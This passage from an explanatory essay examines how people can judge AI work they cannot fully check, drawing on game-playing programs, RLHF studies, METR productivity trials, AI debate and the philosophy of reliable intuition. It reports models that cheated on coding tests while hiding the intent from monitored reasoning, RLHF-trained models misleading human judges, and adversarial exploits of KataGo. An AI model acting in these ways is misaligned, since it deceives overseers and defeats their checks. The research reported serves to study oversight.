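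These checks make it unlikely that memorisation explains everything, which is all the researchers claim, but it could still explain a good deal. Players trained with several programs, and a move memorised from one of them would not count as a match if KataGo preferred a slightly different move. Go players also learn standard corner sequences, which can recur on a board that is otherwise new.

If expert intuition is largely recognition, as Simon argued, learning patterns from a program is a normal way to acquire it. It matters whether the patterns help in new positions, and the improvement after move 20 suggests that some did.

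### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The Go players chose for themselves what to study. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people might not have, and tried to teach them to human players. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, but in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already found many familiar human concepts in its neural network.

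The network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a list of weights, v, that separates lines of play AlphaZero prefers from lines it rejects. If z⁺ is the network's list of numbers at some point in a preferred line, and z⁻ is the list at the same point in a rejected line, then

v · z⁺ should be greater than v · z⁻.

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, the weights (0, 2, −1) give a preferred line with the numbers (5, 3, 1) a score of 5, and a rejected line with (6, 1, 2) a score of 0. The researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected ones and looked for the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimizing this sum sets most weights to zero and makes it more likely that the rest represent a single idea.

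To find which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27 percent of the remainder because the network's numbers for grandmasters' games could account for those concepts about as well as its numbers for AlphaZero's games.

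The four students were all current or former world champions. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. The scores are anonymous:

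| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what these puzzles have in common, so the grandmaster seems to have learned something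 that they could not fully put into words.

However, the study had no control group. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but there were so few that the second set could have been easier by chance. The lesson may also have just taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because such experienced players look for unusual ideas anyway. When the researchers trained the early version of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the concept lessons worked better. The same comparison with people would have resolved much of the uncertainty, but it would have required more grandmasters.

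The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. One considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move. AlphaZero judged that this reply would leave the rook badly placed.

### Doctors and the retina

The best evidence outside games comes from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists could not tell a patient's sex from these photographs and had no reason to think anyone could. Researchers then found that neural networks can do this. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the most accurate network, trained on almost 1.8 million images, could tell which was which about 97 percent of the time.

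Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, tried to find out what such a network was using. They trained one on several thousand photographs and mapped the areas that most affected its answers. Such maps show where to look but not what to look for, like the circles Heimer Carlson drew on photographs of chicks. The researchers therefore used the maps only to suggest differences between the sexes. They measured these differences in 100 new photographs, then tested the promising ones again in another 400.

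Several differences held up. Men's retinas tended to be darker around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and to have more branches in their blood vessels. All the differences were small, and the largest, in the number of branching points, was 0.3 standard deviations. Someone who used only that measurement to tell a man's photograph from a woman's would be right about 58 percent of the time.

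In the published study, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), the team trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the new features. Before training, they did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterwards they improved by 2.63 standard deviations. Because this figure is relative to how much people's scores vary, it can be large even if accuracy remains modest. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points, a rise from 50 to 63 percent would be an improvement of about that size. The Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* reports that the non-experts also improved, so the skill did not depend on clinical experience.

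The doctors had an advantage over the grandmasters, because medical records establish a patient's sex independently of the network. People who had tested the cues also described them to the doctors in words. A 2025 follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, uses a similar network to look for differences in how a diabetic eye disease affects men and women. These differences could matter more for treatment than identifying a patient's sex from an image, which doctors can find out more easily in other ways.

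### A weakness that strong play had hidden

Learning from a program is risky if it has faults that nobody has noticed. In 2022 Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues found that adding one or two irrelevant stones to a Go position could make programs like AlphaZero choose moves that even a beginner could see were bad.

The same year, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo. Ordinary amateurs could beat this program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its best-known strategy was to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surround and capture the ring. KataGo failed to detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

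People could use the strategy too. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents beat every defence.

By 2022 professionals had been studying with superhuman programs for about five years without discovering this weakness. Strong human opponents don't normally try to build the positions that expose it, so even thousands of impressive games revealed little about how a program would handle them. Once someone had demonstrated the trick, a competent amateur could understand why the ring was in danger.

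KataGo also scored the 5.8 million professional moves. A player who learned to ignore the danger to a ring of stones would have received a better score for doing so, because KataGo's evaluations didn't account for that danger either.

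## Trials in which people judge AI work they cannot fully check

Go players can test what they learn from a program by playing more games, but someone who judges an AI system's essay or code may have only a few minutes and no independent way to check it. AI companies train their models partly on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not the answers are correct.

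### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. It used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote short programs.

The team then recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

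For the questions, the team tried one reward model built for the task and a more general one based on people's preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to build a reward model, so they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which is roughly how the students checked the programs.

| | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
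| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

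The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group had stopped trying. But the cues they relied on had stopped indicating quality, as with the forged paintings. The trained model's answers contained more convincing invented statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, while the untrained model's were sometimes contradictory. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that the students looked for first. One of them passed every test that a student wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the full set but failed the student's first test.

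It is less clear that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut off most of each passage. In about 87 percent of cases, what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it had no way to recognise the right answer, and the trained model could learn only to sound right.

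Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, instead of staying near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy was little better than chance, so most of the gain came from letting the models read the text. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the trials with people.

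Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with little time cannot check a long source either. They also said that many developers cut off long texts. Their critics accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

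The trial is therefore poor evidence about how often normal training misleads people. It is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor whoever rewards it can tell which answer is right, which could easily be the case with superhuman work.

Later evidence is consistent with Wen's result. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. On one of the tests, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The researchers did not measure how many people believed the misleading language.

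### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI system is helping them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

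Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 percent.

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not, so they were not bad at judging time in general. The actual times came from their own reports, so they had recorded the evidence against their impression. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Kahneman and Klein warn about this kind of missing feedback. Some programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for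 working faster.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. METR (2025) thought it was much safer to conclude that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than that AI slows programmers down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 percent for the returning programmers and 4 percent for the newcomers, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks from the trial that they did not want to do without AI. METR therefore thinks the real savings were probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large they were.

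To avoid this problem, METR has since tried giving everyone AI and comparing an older model with a newer one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Programmers who feel that AI makes them faster may well now be right, but the feeling is still a poor measure of the benefit because it was just as strong when it was wrong.

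In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable it made their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the version of the question. METR could inspect the work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they adjusted their answers because they knew about the first trial, though their work may also differ from other people's. If they did adjust their answers, people can partly correct a misleading feeling once they know how accurate it has been.

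A programmer may also fail to notice problems that using AI creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual output grew with AI. The time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output.

### Two AI systems arguing

AI debate is one proposal for helping a person judge AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and the person decides which has the better case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One AI claims that a function returns the wrong value. The AI that wrote the code defends it by citing the manual for a software library. The first AI replies that the installed version of the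 library differs from the one in the manual. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

Early trials were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for both possible answers to hard questions about a text, but the arguments did not make people more accurate. Longer exchanges worked better in a 2023 trial by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which people who had read a text debated questions about it in front of judges who had not read it. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer.

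In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88 percent of the time with the help of AI debaters, compared with 60 percent without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill is less dangerous when both sides have it. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people also judged disputed claims about COVID-19 better with AI debate than with a single AI adviser, though debate helped less when people began with sceptical views.

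The judges in the trials by Michael and Khan had a lot of help, because one debater always defended the right answer and the judges could tell which quotations came from the text. The debaters' main advantage was having read something the judge had not, whereas an overseer may have every line of a proof and still be unable to follow it. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with weaker AI models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Most recent experiments have used AI judges, so it is uncertain how well people would do.

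Debate can also fail when a dishonest debater's opponent knows that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it. In trials that Beth Barnes described in 2020, a debater could cause this by breaking an easy question into many hard ones. For example, an argument might have 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. If the opponent has to attack a single step, it will almost always choose a sound one and lose.

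Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, under which the opponent gives each step a probability of being true, and the side making the argument has to show that one of these numbers is too high or too low. If one of 100 steps is false, a fair estimate for each is 99 percent. If the opponent treats the steps as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The opponent can win if it has good reason to doubt the argument, even if it cannot say which step is false.

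Some correct arguments will lose under these rules. A sound argument with 100 steps that each look 99 percent likely also gets only 37 percent, because small doubts about the steps add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of safety. They have proved the method works under certain assumptions but have not tried it with human judges. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

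### How much it means to feel convinced

Usually a person hears from only one AI system, and AI systems have become very persuasive. In *This House Debates AI*, raters judged Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, the winner in 51.2 percent of 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. By June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

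The donations show that the persuasion affected what people did as well as what they said in a survey. Giving to charity is not a mistake, however, so the donations are not evidence that anyone came to believe something false.

The better an AI system is at persuading people of any claim, true or false, the less a person learns from feeling convinced. Suppose that half of the claims a judge hears are true. A clumsy advocate convinces the judge of 70 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, so a claim that convinces the judge is true 78 percent of the time. A brilliant advocate convinces the judge of 95 percent of the true claims and 80 percent of the false ones. Being convinced may feel the same to the judge, but a convincing claim is now true only 54 percent of the time.

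The problem is less serious if the advocate is much better at arguing for true claims than for false ones. But the advocate may not be, since longer AI explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When the written reasoning stops matching the work

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer could check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training can remove these signs. They trained a model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. At first its written reasoning often stated the plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised reasoning that showed an intent to cheat, the model largely stopped writing about cheating but still cheated often.

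Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved much more than it had. The penalty applied to what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by writing something different. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. An overseer who rejects work whenever the reasoning looks suspicious could have the same effect if developers trained the model on those rejections.

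An omission can be hard to notice even without such a penalty. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both now old models, used a hint to choose their answer, their reasoning mentioned it in only about 25 percent and 39 percent of cases, respectively.

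The neonatal nurses could look at the infant, but an overseer who sees only an AI system's report depends on the system to include the warning signs. A report that omits one may read more smoothly than one that mentions it. If a missing file blocked part of the work and the report omits this, the overseer would learn more by opening the folder than by rereading the report.

### People who did find faults

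The programmers who misjudged their speed in METR's first trial seem to have judged AI-written code quite well. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to the code they kept. Their finished work was of similar quality with and without AI. Several complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge of their projects that they had built up over years. Skill at judging code but not speed fits Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise well. Programmers find out whether code works by running it and having colleagues review it, but they get no such feedback on how much time AI saves them. The evidence of skill is only indirect, because Becker and colleagues did not count the faults that the programmers missed.

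Chandna and colleagues, who found the flaw in Wen's experiment, also began with something that looked odd. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They then checked a model that Wen's team had released from an earlier stage of training, which answered B in 88.5 percent of cases. This made them suspicious enough to read the code, where they found the shortened passages.

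A reader with three minutes for a single answer could not have noticed this, because one answer of "B" looks normal. Chandna and colleagues could see thousands of answers at once, knew that the letters should have been about evenly split, and had time to look for the cause. The frequent AI users who were so good at recognising AI-written articles had also seen a lot of AI output before the test.

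In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that someone had planted to mislead them. The criticism pointed to specific problems that people could check against the text.

Specialists do not check everything AI gives them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more scientific expertise. They seem to have directed their attention sensibly, but the study does not report how many errors they caught or missed.

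The amount of AI work may overwhelm even people who can judge it. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Relying on AI can also prevent people from learning to judge its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse than the others at understanding, reading and debugging the code, and on average they did not save much time. METR's programmers had spent years writing code for their projects before they had to judge what an AI system wrote, and people who start with AI may never get that practice.

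## Whether reliable intuition without reasons counts as understanding

Suppose an overseer with years of practice has a long record of unexplained doubts about AI work that usually turn out to be right. They feel that a new piece of work is flawed, and it is. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether people in similar cases have knowledge or have only guessed well. Most also think that understanding the work would take more than knowing whether it is sound.

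### Knowledge without reasons

A lucky guess can be right, so philosophers generally agree that knowledge requires more than a true belief. Many used to say that the believer must also have good reasons. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed a different condition, now called reliabilism: a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Sight, memory and careful reasoning meet this condition, but wishful thinking and guesswork don't. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that David Armstrong had earlier compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature.

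Chick sexers became a favourite example in this debate. Richard Foley, who used it in 1987, thought that knowledge does not require rational belief, so a sexer might know a chick's sex without having good reasons to believe it. Robert Brandom retold the story in 1998 and added a claim he had heard, that sexers think they judge by sight but actually go by smell. The popular story about chick sexers is partly wrong, but the philosophical point depends only on such a person being possible.

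Brandom accepted that someone could know things through reliable intuition without having reasons. He imagined an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery at a glance but doesn't trust her impressions, and always runs laboratory tests before she publishes. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. They can reasonably say that she knew before she tested, even though she would deny it. But her record gives the colleagues a reason to trust her impressions. Brandom concluded that reliability can stand in for reasons in particular cases but not everywhere, because somebody has to be able to reason about who is reliable.

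In 1980 Laurence BonJour described an imaginary case meant to show that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought the belief was irrational from Norman's own point of view and so could not be justified.

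In a 1990 case by Keith Lehrer, which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes in full, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He doesn't wonder much about these thoughts and never checks them against a thermometer. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is correct.

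Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs, and that clairvoyance resembles items on the bad list, whatever the story says about Norman's reliability. Wallis makes a similar point in *Internalism and Irrationality*. He replaces clairvoyance with an unnamed, perfectly reliable process and finds it no longer obvious that Norman lacks knowledge. James Beebe, in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer leaves out the long and difficult adaptation people go through when they acquire a new sense. Beebe says that readers who learn about this adaptation stop thinking that Truetemp's beliefs would be unjustified.

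Other philosophers keep the reliability requirement but add a condition. Jack Lyons requires that the ability developed through learning and inborn constraints, which rules out a sudden gift like Norman's. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* compares Truetemp with an archer who has practised for years under a teacher, and argues that Truetemp has a reliable process but no skill. A trained overseer comes much closer to meeting these conditions than Norman or Truetemp.

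It is hard to know how much weight the two cases deserve. *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just read a clear case of knowledge. Philosophers' verdicts about imaginary people are also intuitions, and philosophers get no feedback on them.

The Norman and Truetemp cases also leave out what matters most for oversight, a track record that someone has checked. An overseer with hundreds of scored judgments has a reason to trust a new judgment, although that reason comes from the record rather than the work being judged. Even BonJour's supporters could accept that. Their objection applies to an untested overseer, who may judge very well but can't know it or show it to anyone else.

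### Accounts of understanding

Someone can know that a program is faulty because a trustworthy colleague told them, yet have no idea why it is faulty. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so means being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar new cases.

A program that finds the same date next year by adding 365 days gives the wrong answer whenever 29 February falls in between. A reviewer who understands this can explain the fault and recognize it in a program that subtracts 365 days to find last year's date. A reviewer who has only a reliable feeling that the program is wrong is more like someone with a trustworthy colleague who never gives reasons. On Hills's account, this reviewer may know that the program is wrong but doesn't understand why.

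Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that understanding does not require an explanation. He thought it depends on the knowledge a good explanation provides, such as knowledge of causes or of what had to happen, and that people can sometimes get this knowledge in other ways. He said he never properly understood why planets sometimes seem to move backwards until he saw it demonstrated in a planetarium. A visitor can see the Earth overtaking a slower planet, and may grasp the cause without being able to put it into words.

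On Lipton's view, understanding can be tacit, but not every reliable intuition counts as understanding. For example, radiologists who sense cancer at a glance don't learn anything about its causes from doing so.

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test in 2005 that some intuitions can pass. They say a theory is intelligible to scientists if those scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Their example is a gas in a closed container. Someone who pictures the gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see without a formula that heating it makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. According to Richard Feynman, Dirac had a similar standard and said that he understood an equation when he could work out what its solutions would be like without solving it.

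Researchers could score this kind of understanding by testing predictions. They could ask an overseer what would happen to a bridge designed by an AI system if the traffic doubled, then run the calculation. The overseer would not have to explain the answer. The feeling of understanding would be a much worse test, since clear writing alone can produce it. But de Regt and Dieks were writing about people who use a theory. An oracle that always gave true answers would not make anything intelligible to the people who consulted it, and a hunch that a design is sound or unsound, with no further detail, is rather like an oracle's answer.

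These accounts concern understanding of the work, which an overseer can have without understanding their own judgment. For example, a mathematician may be able to prove that line 12 of an argument is false without knowing what made them look at it, and for most purposes only the proof matters.

### What an overseer has to do

Philosophers may never agree on what "understanding" means, but an overseer's job can be broken into tasks, and reliable intuition helps with some much more than others.

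Intuition is most useful for noticing errors. The fire captain ordered his crew out of the house before he knew there was a fire in the basement, and doing so required none of the abilities on Hills's list.

The radiologists could not say where the cancer was, and an overseer may likewise sense that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. Suppose that an argument has 40 steps and one is false. A reviewer who can check individual steps but senses only that "something is wrong" will check about 20 on average before finding it. If the reviewer can narrow the search to five steps, the average falls to three. If nobody can check the steps, an overseer who can't locate the error can offer little more than a warning.

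Experts who recognize a problem in a familiar situation often also know how to fix it, as most of Klein's fire commanders did. An overseer who recognizes a problem in superhuman work is less likely to know how to correct it, because changing one step may break others that the overseer can't follow. Checking whether a change would do this requires some grasp of how the steps depend on one another.

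The ability to foresee a system's behaviour in new conditions is close to what de Regt and Dieks require for understanding. A good record on familiar cases is weak evidence of this ability. For example, Go professionals studied with superhuman programs for years without noticing KataGo's weakness. An overseer who regularly predicted such failures would understand something about the system, even if they could not say what.

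An overseer can try to justify a decision to others by saying, "When I have felt like this before, there was a serious flaw eight times out of ten." That may persuade a manager to delay a release, but the people responsible for the work can't answer it or learn from it, because it contains nothing about the work.

### Whether a record is enough

Scientists already rely on processes that no human can follow, such as climate simulations that may involve more steps than anyone could read in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know all the elements that bear on whether its result is right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that researchers can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if it usually gives trustworthy ones. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good cup from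 a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Durán later extended the argument from simulations to algorithms in general, as an alternative to requiring that people be able to see how the algorithms work. The argument could also be extended to the overseer's brain. A hospital would rather have a radiologist who is right but can't explain why than an articulate one who is wrong. People can also invent reasons, as the experiments on swapped photographs showed, whereas a score on a fair test is hard to fake.

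Durán and Formanek are more demanding than this makes them sound. They list four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematics behind it. Validation compares its results with the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers look for results that several different models share.
- **History.** Similar methods have succeeded or failed in the past.
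- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the simulation and its results.

An intuition can have a track record, and researchers can validate it by comparing it with outcomes. They can test its robustness by checking whether several overseers who rely on different cues agree. But they can't verify it, because there is no written specification to check it against. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak support by itself, since it can be idiosyncratic. Unlike Goldman, they require researchers to give reasons for thinking that their checks are reliable. Their argument therefore supports relying on an opaque judgment only when someone can defend the way it was tested.

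An overseer's measured reliability also depends on how their past cases are grouped. Suppose they have judged 500 pieces of AI work and were right about 450 (90 percent). They were right about 388 of 400 routine bug fixes (97 percent), but only 62 of 100 new algorithms. A new algorithm for fixing bugs could be counted in either group, so it is unclear which rate applies to it. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it has troubled reliabilists since Goldman's first paper. Wallis's answer is to specify the task exactly. That is good advice for anyone keeping such a record, although a novel piece of work may not fit any task already in it.

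Reliability can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weather forecasts, which are better than they were twenty years ago, so it is unclear which years should count toward their reliability. An overseer's record may become less relevant each time developers release a new model.

The person keeping the record must not use the intuition being tested to judge whether it was right. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she concludes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such matches she decides that the gauge is accurate. Her test could never have shown the gauge to be wrong. An overseer who counts a doubt as correct because the work still seems wrong on a second look makes the same mistake.

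### The case for requiring reasons

An overseer's record shows how they did on past cases. Reasons can show whether those cases resemble the present one, and they let other people find mistakes. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that people responsible for a computer system must justify believing its results rather than assume they are correct, because an error may have serious moral and legal consequences.

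A recent review of a safety argument shows how other people can examine a reason once it is stated. Google DeepMind had published a "safety case", a structured argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little support for this premise and called it "an intuitive analogy".

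They also found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in newly installed code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, but not stealth.

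The second example is weaker than the first, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses or a large number of casualties. Both examples were also accidents, and a deliberate saboteur might face closer scrutiny afterwards. But readers can debate these examples only because DeepMind wrote its premise down. If an experienced employee had said that the model felt safe, the reviewers could have asked about the employee's record but not looked for counterexamples.

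However, a hospital that required reasons for every judgment would have ignored the neonatal nurses' unexplained suspicions and delayed treatment for some very sick infants.

### Raising an alarm without giving approval

A compromise is to let people stop work for a closer look because of an unexplained intuition, but never release work on that basis. Some experts already behave like this. According to Horsey, bird-watchers generally think that identifying a bird by its overall look needs some objective confirmation. Brandom's pottery expert goes further and tests everything.

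Suppose an overseer sees 1,000 pieces of AI work, of which 50 are flawed. They feel uneasy about 40 of the flawed pieces and 95 of the sound ones. Only about 30 percent of these 135 pieces are flawed, so rejecting them all would throw away 95 sound pieces, perhaps including the most original work. Checking them instead would still find 40 of the 50 flawed pieces. Among the 865 pieces that feel fine, ten are flawed, or about 1.2 percent. That might be acceptable for changes to a website, but not if a single flaw could do enormous damage.

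The overseer is equally skilled at raising doubts and approving work, but mistakes in the two uses have different consequences. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary check, while a false approval releases flawed work. This difference matters even more if an AI system has learned to fool the overseer completely, as a skilled forger can fool a critic, because the overseer's doubts and approvals would then both be worthless.

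Wallis discusses an example that shows another reason approval is harder. A city dweller who can recognise barns only if they are red can know that a particular red building is a barn, but can't know how many barns there are in the county. Similarly, an overseer who is good at spotting certain errors can know that one is present without being able to tell that a piece of work has no errors.

The compromise works only if people can do the further checks and don't treat the overseer's silence as approval. A busy team that releases everything the overseer doesn't question is relying on intuition to approve its work, even if its rules require further checks. If both conditions are met, this position fits the evidence better than the other two. It uses unexplained intuition for the one task at which it is clearly good, and leaves approval to tests and arguments that other people can examine.

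### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a rule on human oversight in Article 14. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
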